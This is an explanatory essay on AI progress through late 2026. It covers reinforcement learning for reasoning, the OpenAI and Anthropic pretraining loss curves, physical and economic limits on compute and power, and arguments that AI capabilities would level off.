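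Suppose a base model gets a certain kind of maths problem right once in 100 attempts. The developer has it make 1,000 attempts, and a program marks about ten of them correct. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps in those ten more likely. Perhaps 5% of attempts succeed in the next round, then 20%, then 60%. The base model could already produce correct solutions, but only rarely, and the training made them common.

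Reinforcement learning works only if some attempts succeed. If the base model solved a problem once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of including a success, and the model would have almost nothing to learn from. A better base model therefore lets reinforcement learning start on more problems, which is one reason pretraining still matters to a company whose recent gains came from later stages of training.

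Writing out intermediate steps helps because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. The model can store intermediate results in the text it writes, and it can go back and find mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve a 20-step problem 36% of the time. If it catches and fixes half its errors, it gets each step right 97.5% of the time and solves the whole problem 60% of the time. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that using more compute to answer could beat using a model 14 times larger, on problems where the small model already had some chance of success.

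Developers then also trained the models to use tools. OpenAI says it trained o3 to reason about when and how to use them, so that it can, for example, run code partway through an answer and continue from the result.

Anthropic's models showed the same pattern as OpenAI's. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140. However, progress sped up on only three of the four measures of ability that Epoch AI examined. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work.

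The speed-up also came at different times at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, breaks the ECI record down by laboratory. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both doublings came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it later. The doublings don't show whether the new rates will last. But Sutskever's search for the next thing to scale had already succeeded when Reuters quoted him, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier.

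### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Most people had expected the next gains to come from reinforcement learning too, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply. On the fitted line, it dropped by about 0.12 between February and mid-November 2026, compared with roughly 0.07 over the previous three-plus years. There are several explanations, and more than one could be true.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says the null hypothesis to beat is that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no successful run had yet used. Then it fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw puts GPT-6.2 five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest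 training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to apply the accumulated research and then use spare compute on a larger run.

The losses of particular models support this. GPT-5.5, from 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from February 2025, so the first part of the "acceleration" only brought OpenAI back to where its own largest model had been a year before. Only later models improved on that. Over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, the fitted lines imply an average fall of about 0.047 a year, which is about twice the slope before February 2026 and less than a third of the slope after it. If the catching-up account is right, the pace should drop back towards roughly that average once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

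**More compute can't explain most of the fall in loss**, though larger runs surely helped. Suppose GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4o, as outsiders commonly assume, and that this accounts for the whole 0.028 difference in their losses. Suppose also that each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by another 0.028, which is generous because the scaling law predicts diminishing returns. A fall of 0.12 would then need a little over four tenfold increases, or roughly 15,000 times the compute. Even if GPT-4.5 used only three times GPT-4o's compute, the fall would require about a hundredfold increase in nine months. OpenAI must have found better methods, better text or both. Better text is a plausible candidate because Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from training recipes in their experiments on small models.

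**AI did some of the research.** By 2026 AI systems were writing much of the code at the leading laboratories, so they probably sped up pretraining research as well. But work that had accumulated over two years must have begun in 2024, when coding agents were poor. According to Lorica, Pachocki also thinks the big effect is still to come, with AI contributing to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms that could arrive as early as 2027. The timing of one bend in a chart doesn't show how much of the work was done by AI and how much by OpenAI's human researchers, and the company has not said.

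**The chart may exaggerate the change.** The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out test set is small.

A small test set adds noise, but noise alone would not normally produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall, especially when every model is tested on the same files. The distortion would have to come from something that changed over time. Ord suggested one possibility: developers now train their models with more emphasis on code, and OpenAI measured loss only on code. Ivanov tested a version of this on 19 open-weight models of between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured their losses separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses rose and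 fell together, and his main result hardly changed with the mixture he used. This gives some reassurance about using code, although OpenAI may weight its training data differently from the makers of open models. If OpenAI's engineers wrote some of the test code with help from its earlier models, newer models might also predict that code unusually well.

Changes to tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also complicate the comparison. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 300 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 285 longer tokens and a new model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 270, but the loss per token is 0.947. The new model would look worse by the equivalent of two years of OpenAI's old trend. OpenAI's chart may not correct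 for this. If it doesn't, the tokenizer change could have hidden some real progress during the flat stretch around 2024. It would not produce a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The strongest reason to doubt the bend comes from the capability scores. GPT-4.5 gained 10 ECI points with a 0.028 fall in loss. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year should add about 56 points a year, but the ECI frontier has been rising by 16.6. The rate comes from only one pair of models, and a point may be harder to gain at 155 than at 130, but the gap is large enough to need explaining. Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026, as Techkoll reports.

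On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely moves. Neither index limits how much a model can write. On this view, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mainly because its models made better use of long reasoning. In 2026 the base models improved quickly but the gains from long reasoning were smaller, so scores rose at about the same speed as before. METR describes the note as a possible explanation that has had less review than its usual research. One could test it by scoring the same models with reasoning turned off, which should show the jump in early 2026 if the explanation is right.

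The catching-up account and the METR explanation are compatible and require no unusual assumptions. Other measurements point the same way, though less sharply, which is evidence against a pure artefact.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures cover models from Claude 1, in 2023, to some it had not released by December 2026. Outsiders can compare the shape of this curve with OpenAI's, but not its height.

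Before 2026, OpenAI's loss was fairly flat, while Anthropic's kept falling. According to METR's later comment on the two series, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster since then, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had not flattened beforehand. The last three models on Anthropic's curve are unreleased and date from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model's loss dropped substantially and that its capability score was well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

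This is the best evidence that the 2024 plateau was specific to OpenAI and not a limit of pretraining. Both companies could draw on the same public internet, so if a shortage of text or a floor in the loss had stopped OpenAI, it should have stopped Anthropic at about the same time. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet showed no fall over eight months, but they were successive versions of one model size, and Anthropic's later models did better. Anthropic was also one of the three companies in Bloomberg's story, so a lab can evidently have a disappointing training run and still make steady progress over a few years.

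The third company, Google, is harder to judge. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of its Gemini project, said in November 2025 that the pretraining gain from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any the team had seen and that there were "no walls in sight". He had a product to promote, and he gave no loss figures. A year later, Don't Worry About the Vase was still calling on Google to publish them.

Like Pachocki, Kaplan considers loss useful, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He disclosed Anthropic's curve partly to argue that any agreement to limit the pace of development should not rely on it alone. A limit based only on the curve would miss the Sonnet models, for example.

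### The Stanford panel's case

Twelve days before OpenAI published its figures, the AI100 panel, whose members included the computer scientists Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker, warned of a shortage of data and affordable compute for scaling. The panel expected better algorithms and longer reasoning to take over, so it did not predict a halt.

Much of the panel's case is about money. Constantin reports the panel's view that investment in data centres and chips has already surpassed earlier booms and is straining energy and freshwater supplies. The economic benefits do not yet show up in national statistics or companies' returns, and the panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". This worry is reasonable for scaling in particular, because each further step costs ten times as much as the last.

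The loss figures count against the strongest reading of the panel's claim, that pretraining can no longer improve models. Two companies were still reducing their loss in November 2026, at least one of them much faster than before. The figures don't contradict the narrower claim that adding compute and text has become a poor way to make progress. If the calculation about OpenAI's compute is even roughly right, most of the 2026 fall came from better methods and data, which is broadly what the panel said would have to happen. The panel seems to have been right to play down brute scaling, but it was probably too quick to treat that as the end of progress from pretraining.

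The published losses are less informative about data, because both companies measured loss only on code. The figures also don't show how much new text each model needed.

Neither company published the compute behind each point on its curve. The closest available figure is Sam McCandlish's upper bound of 10^26 operations for most of the 2026 Claude models, many of which took far fewer. An H100-type chip sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a run of 10^26 takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. That is far less than the tens of billions of dollars that the largest companies spend on data centres each year. But this estimate leaves out experiments, failed runs and the computation that customers use, which account for much of the spending, so Anthropic's total bill may still be as alarming as the panel thinks.

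## How close are the limits on chips, power and computation?

A developer with unlimited money could still run short of computation, the second input that the AI100 panel called scarce. Physics sets a minimum for the heat that chips produce and the time that signals take to travel between them. The supply of chips and power depends on the factories and power stations that people are willing to build, which take years to complete.

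### The least energy a calculation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. The minimum for one bit is

E = kT·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, could therefore pay for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

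Ordinary logic erases information all the time. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, which is 0 for three of the four possible inputs. Nobody can tell from a 0 which inputs produced it, so information is lost and the chip must give off heat as a result.

The research organisation Forethought used this to calculate a limit for AI chips in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 2 × 10^15 such operations a second on 700 watts, or 3 × 10^12 per joule, which is about a ten-millionth of the limit. (Forethought estimated a smaller gap, a factor of about one to three million, because it started from a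 somewhat better figure for today's chips.) Leading chips have become about 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that pace, closing a ten-millionfold gap would take almost fifty years.

The main assumption behind Landauer's bound, a proved minimum on the heat a computer releases, is that the computer erases information. A reversible computer, whose inputs could always be recovered from its outputs, would not be subject to it. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes an experiment in which a reversible operation released about 0.01 kT of heat, far below the bound, while irreversible operations released much more than the bound. No commercial AI chip works reversibly. Ordinary chips will also stay well above the bound, because only infinitely slow erasure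 can reach it and faster erasure releases more heat.

It is hard to forecast when chips will reach Landauer's bound, even though the law behind it is firm. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated 15 to 60 years. The 15-year estimate assumed that energy efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, as it had from 1946 to 2009, and that every transistor on a chip discards a bit in every computation. Efficiency now doubles about every two years, which makes the later end of the range more likely.

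### What today's kind of chip can reach

Engineers will meet other obstacles long before the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient chips could become if they keep using CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors.

A chip spends most of its energy on switching transistors and charging the wires between them. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and Ho and colleagues allowed between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules per switch. They give the minimum as 4 × 10^−21 joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the error doesn't matter with ranges this wide. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in a typical operation. Real chips also need control circuits, so their upper estimate was 3,000. The energy in the wires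 depends on their length and on the square of the voltage, which is about 0.7 volts today and which Ho and colleagues thought might fall to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts.

They drew values at random from these ranges many times and got a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. A multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy with 16-bit numbers as with 4-bit ones, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so efficiency could improve 207-fold before reaching the limit. One standard deviation is about a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips will reach the central estimate 16 years after the H100, in about 2038.

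This is a method limit, since designers could leave CMOS behind, but it also lies beyond what the industry has promised. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues used projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and they treated that as the pessimistic end of their range.

Electricity is a small part of the price of computation today. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became much cheaper, the cost of electricity would limit how far the price of computation could fall.

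### The latency wall

Light travels only 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100's clock, and a large training run spreads its work over many thousands of chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a mathematical model to estimate how large a three-month run could get before moving data between and within the chips slowed it down.

The chips need one another's results, and cutting the work into smaller pieces increases the data they must exchange for each calculation. A chip's share of the work is like a cube whose volume is the arithmetic and whose surface is the numbers the chip must fetch or send. Halving every side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the surface only to a quarter, so the chip moves twice as much data per calculation. As the pieces shrink, the chip eventually spends much of its time waiting for data.

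Faster connections can carry more data, but they do less to reduce latency, the delay before the first data arrives. Some steps in training have to happen in order, however many chips there are. Each batch of text passes through the model's layers one after another, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out corrections. The chips have to apply those corrections before they can start the next batch.

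Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cluster takes 90 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one batch and loses another 10 milliseconds to unavoidable delays. Ten times as many chips would cut the arithmetic to 9 milliseconds but leave the delays unchanged, so a batch would take 19 milliseconds instead of 100. The run would be only 5.3 times as fast, and the chips would be idle more than half the time. No number of chips could make the run more than ten times as fast, because each batch would still take at least 10 milliseconds. At that speed, a three-month run could process about 780 million batches. Developers can put more text in each batch, but beyond a critical size the extra text adds little, since each batch still produces only one round of corrections.

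| Size of a three-month run | What Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect |
| --- | --- |
| 10^28 FLOP | With most current technology, chips begin to lose much of their time to moving data |
| 10^30 FLOP | Even with the fastest specialised connections on sale, delays begin to waste chip time |
| 10^31 FLOP | The run is infeasible, even if the developer accepts that most chip time goes to waste |

They think better connections could make runs at most a hundred times larger. After that, developers would need to get models to learn more from bigger batches, or build models with fewer, wider layers. Both may be hard to achieve.

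The latency wall is a method limit, because the figure of 10^31 depends on how many layers models have and how large a batch can usefully be, as well as on the speed of light. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left some of the data traffic of real models out of their calculation, so the wall could be nearer than they say. They also acknowledge that a drastic change in how models are designed or trained could move it.

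### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

In 2024, when training compute was growing about fourfold a year, Epoch AI asked whether that growth could continue until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
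| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Current types of connection | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would be about as far beyond GPT-4 in computation as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Power would be the first limit, followed by chips.

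Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. The training run forecast for 2030 would use 5,000 times as many operations, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. That is almost a third of the power all American data centres drew in 2024.

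The study treated power as something companies could buy. It estimated that the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that developers could get new gas or solar capacity within three to five years of deciding to build it. Existing power stations were harder to use, because other customers had already contracted for much of their output. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, two utilities objected that it was avoiding its share of grid costs.

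Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extended the forecast to cost. On current trends, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion, or nearly 1% of US output. Epoch AI judged that every trend it examined could continue until 2030, and that a slowdown would most likely come from investors losing confidence, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy.

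### The build-out by late 2026

Epoch AI also publishes the best public measurements of what has happened since, so it is partly checking its own projections. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2025 report projected that installed capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, sales grew about sixfold.

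Power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI forecast. The 2024 study forecast that American data centres would have about 30 GW for AI in 2030, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the whole world already had about that much at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If power is distributed in the same proportion, America had more than 20 GW by the end of 2025. The 2025 report forecast that AI data centres would use 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030, and 30 GW running constantly would already use almost 0.9%.

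Individual sites are growing quickly too. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so the site could complete a run of about 5 × 10^27 operations in three months. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, one site could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 operations in three months by early 2030. That pace may be hard to keep up. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, when the trend would require about 6 million.

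Developers have the hardware for very large training runs but don't seem to be using it that way. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and fourfold growth a year from there would have brought the largest run to around 3 × 10^27 by late 2026. Colossus 2 could do that in about two months. Yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. Epoch AI still estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, but that is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent slowdown. The 2024 forecast covered only what would be feasible, and it has held up well so far.

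Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A growing share of computation goes to answering customers, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that customers' demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. So the AI100 panel was right that computation is scarce. Customers want more of it than the industry can build in a year, even though the industry is building more than ever.

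### Limits on growth and limits on level

Some limits, such as Landauer's bound and the latency wall, cap how much computation anyone can use. Others, such as construction times, chip factories and investors' patience, mostly cap how quickly that amount can grow, which delays reaching any level developers are aiming for. Developers can reach a limit on growth while still far from the limits on the total amount.

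Training runs can't keep growing at their current rate for long, because they have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's 2025 report estimated that one frontier run was using about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity grows 2.3-fold, that share roughly doubles every year, and in about 2031 one run would need every AI chip in the world. Before then, the growth of runs would have to slow to about the growth rate of the chip supply. The latest figure for growth in chip sales is 2.5-fold a year.

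If investors also stopped increasing their spending, runs could grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year. The table shows how many years it would take, at each growth rate, to get from a run of 2 × 10^29 to the latency thresholds. Each figure is log(threshold ÷ 2 × 10^29) ÷ log(growth rate).

| Threshold (FLOP) | Fourfold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 1.49-fold a year |
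| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^30, delays begin to waste chip time | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 × 10^30, bottom of Epoch AI's range | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 10^31, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's wall | 2.8 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| 10^32, top of Epoch AI's range | 4.5 | 6.8 | 15.6 |

A developer that reached 2 × 10^29 at the end of 2030 would reach the limit of 10^31 in late 2033 if growth stayed fourfold a year, or in early 2035 if it slowed to 2.5-fold after 2030. A slowdown that started now would cause a much longer delay. A developer on the fourfold path would have a run of about 8 × 10^26 at the end of 2026. If its runs then grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 2 × 10^29 in early 2033 and the limit in 2037.

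Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected in 2024 that developers would reach the limit in about seven years. Even if they are right about where the limit is, the date could be wrong by many years, because it depends mostly on spending.

### Have chips stopped improving?

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made the strongest case that a ceiling on computation is close. Dettmers is known for methods of running models with low-precision numbers. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* starts with the problem of moving data. A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient but help much less with the fetching, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Manufacturers could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but memory could not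 supply them with numbers fast enough.

Dettmers thinks the performance of chips relative to their cost stopped improving around 2018. He says manufacturers have since relied on one-time changes, such as faster memory stacked beside the processor. The clearest example is precision, which went from 32-bit numbers to 16, then 8, then 4. He argues that any further change in precision would only trade one kind of efficiency for another. He expects gains from better links between chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

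He accepts the scaling law and its steeply diminishing returns. In his view, exponentially improving chips used to keep the cost of each gain roughly constant, and without such improvement the cost rises exponentially. He estimated that scaling could continue for one more year, or maybe two.

In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) told a Stanford audience that new generations of chip technology are taking longer to arrive, and that demand for computation is growing about twice as fast as chips improve.

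Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers's essay a week later. Fu has a commercial interest in the answer, as he is also a vice-president at Together AI, which sells AI computation. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 perform only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips are capable of, and that chips running models for users often reach less than 10%. He also pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had barely come into use.

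Better chip utilisation would delay the limits by less than it seems. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five at most, which is a little over a year of fourfold growth. Training with 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers might double it again, and the combined factor of ten equals about 20 months of growth. Dettmers himself points out that some of the unused 80% goes to moving data, and the two men were still arguing about it a month later in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

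Fu's point about new hardware has held up better. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. That is consistent with Dettmers's view that progress comes in occasional jumps, but not with a peak in 2018. Dettmers may also be too pessimistic about memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how well chips run AI models that counts memory and communication as well as arithmetic. On that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

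Dettmers's two-year prediction runs until December 2027. Costs are rising as he described, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. If the cost of the $200 billion cluster forecast for 2030 grew at that rate for two more years, it would reach about $2.5 trillion, or around 8% of US output. But he mostly showed that scaling gets expensive, whereas he predicted that it would end. The claim in his title goes further still, and would follow only if AI could not improve much without more computation. He argues that current model designs are close to optimal and that new ideas bring ever smaller gains. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026, and most of that fall must have come from better methods or data, which is evidence against his argument.

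### How far away the physical limits are

Forethought tried to measure all the remaining room for improvement on one scale, "effective compute", on which a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the operations counts as a tenfold increase.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- |
| Better software | About 12 |
| Better chips, current technology | About 2 |
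| Better chips, up to Landauer's bound | About 6 in total |
| More chips, using solar power on Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | About 14 in total |

The estimate for software is the largest of those that matter in the near term, and it has the weakest support. Forethought estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and assumed that a future GPT-6 would need 10^29 to train. If software could learn as much per operation as the brain, it could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Forethought added another four to ten because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution did not optimise brains for it, then took the middle of the range. It called the whole note rough.

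The assumption that GPT-6 would use 10^29 operations was wrong. The model OpenAI released under that name in 2026 cannot have used that many, because Colossus 2 would need more than five years to perform them. If it used 10^27, for example, and is as capable as Forethought expected, two of the twelve orders of magnitude have already been used up.

The figure of five for chips on Earth comes from multiplying two guesses. Forethought assumed that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power could raise total energy use about 3,000-fold. The first could happen soon. If the computing power of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency improves by 40% a year, their power use will grow about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, AI would be using 10% of the world's present electricity supply by about 2030 and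 30% by about 2032. Growth has to slow by then unless the world builds power stations far faster than it ever has. Computing power would then grow only as fast as new power stations and better chips allowed. Even with no new power, a 40% yearly gain in efficiency would increase it tenfold every seven years, until chips neared the limits of CMOS.

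## What became of forecasts that AI abilities would level off?

Chips, power and text limit what developers can put into a model, but some researchers have argued that AI abilities would stall regardless of these inputs. Yann LeCun based this argument on how language models generate text, Iris van Rooij and colleagues on a theorem about learning, and Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, on the shape of a chart. METR's time horizons are the best available check on these arguments, although they mostly cover software work and have critics too.

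### Errors that compound

In talks in the spring of 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called language models of the current design "doomed" because they write one token at a time. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

A model that gets each token right 99% of the time would finish a thousand-token answer correctly with probability 0.99^1,000, or about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

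The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that errors are permanent. A model that makes a mistake in the fifth line of a calculation can notice it in the ninth and redo the step. A model that can run code can also learn from a failed test that it made an error. Suppose that in each step a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. As the answer gets longer, the fraction of steps in which the model is on track approaches r/(e + r). The table uses e = 0.01 throughout, and r = 0.1 in the last column.

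| Steps | Errors are permanent | Half of errors fixed at once, the rest permanent | 10% chance per step of recovering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Fixing half the errors immediately only halves the error rate e, and the chance of success still shrinks towards zero. Being able to go back and correct errors later changes the outcome. Reasoning models routinely do this because reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and so favours attempts in which the model corrected its own mistakes.

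Some errors are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file or misreading the question and never returning to it. LeCun's formula still applies to those, with e as the rate of errors that the model never repairs. But the formula doesn't set a ceiling, because each halving of e doubles the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is about 0.69/e, which is 69 steps at e = 0.01 and 690 at e = 0.001. Sinha and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that ever smaller improvements in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. For abilities to level off, e would have to stop falling, and LeCun gave no reason why it should.

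The formula also assumes that errors are random and equally likely everywhere, which doesn't match the test results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data, in which each model attempts each task several times. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets should be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks in the range from 90 minutes to three hours and always failed another third. Much of the failure seems to come from things a model cannot do at all, and later models have learned to do many of them.

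### A theorem about learning from data

In 2024 van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues published "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science". They said it proved that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as needed and use any learning method. The engineer has to find a program of limited length that responds to situations as a person might, and the program only has to do this noticeably more often than chance.

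They then showed that anyone with an efficient way of finding such programs could also solve a problem known to be NP-hard, which is to tell from labelled examples whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. A fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others that no one knows how to solve quickly, and nearly all computer scientists believe there is no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that the engineer's task is intractable, and that any AI systems built in the near future would be at best decoys.

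Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied within months, in "Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable". Van Rooij and colleagues' proof assumes, without justification, that the examples of "human behaviour" can follow any pattern. It needs this assumption because it treats arbitrary instances of the hard problem as examples of human behaviour. Human behaviour follows particular patterns, and a problem that is hard for arbitrary patterns may be easy for those.

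Suppose, for example, that each situation consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, so there are about a billion possible situations, and the response is also yes or no. If the responses follow no pattern, a million examples cover 0.1% of the situations and don't help predict the rest. But if the response always matches the majority of the 30 facts, a few hundred examples are enough to predict nearly all the responses.

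Guerzhoy thought the proof would be difficult to repair. A repaired version would have to define "human-like" exactly and account for the learning system's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some patterns over others. A simpler objection is that the argument covers too much. It uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would apply to reading handwritten digits, which neural networks that LeCun helped design were doing on bank cheques in the 1990s.

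Morgenstern's bound on the Fourier transform was also a sound proof that people applied beyond its assumptions. METR's measurements don't directly test van Rooij's theorem, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with problem size and implies no particular time horizon. But unless someone shows that human behaviour is among the hard cases, the theorem gives no reason to expect AI abilities to stall at any level.

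### A sigmoid fitted to fifteen models

Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used METR's data. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which corresponds to exponential growth, and the line explained 98% of the variation. It had rejected a sigmoid because the fitted inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the horizons themselves, using the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

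A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, from July, had one of 109 minutes, according to the older estimates listed by METR (2026). The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

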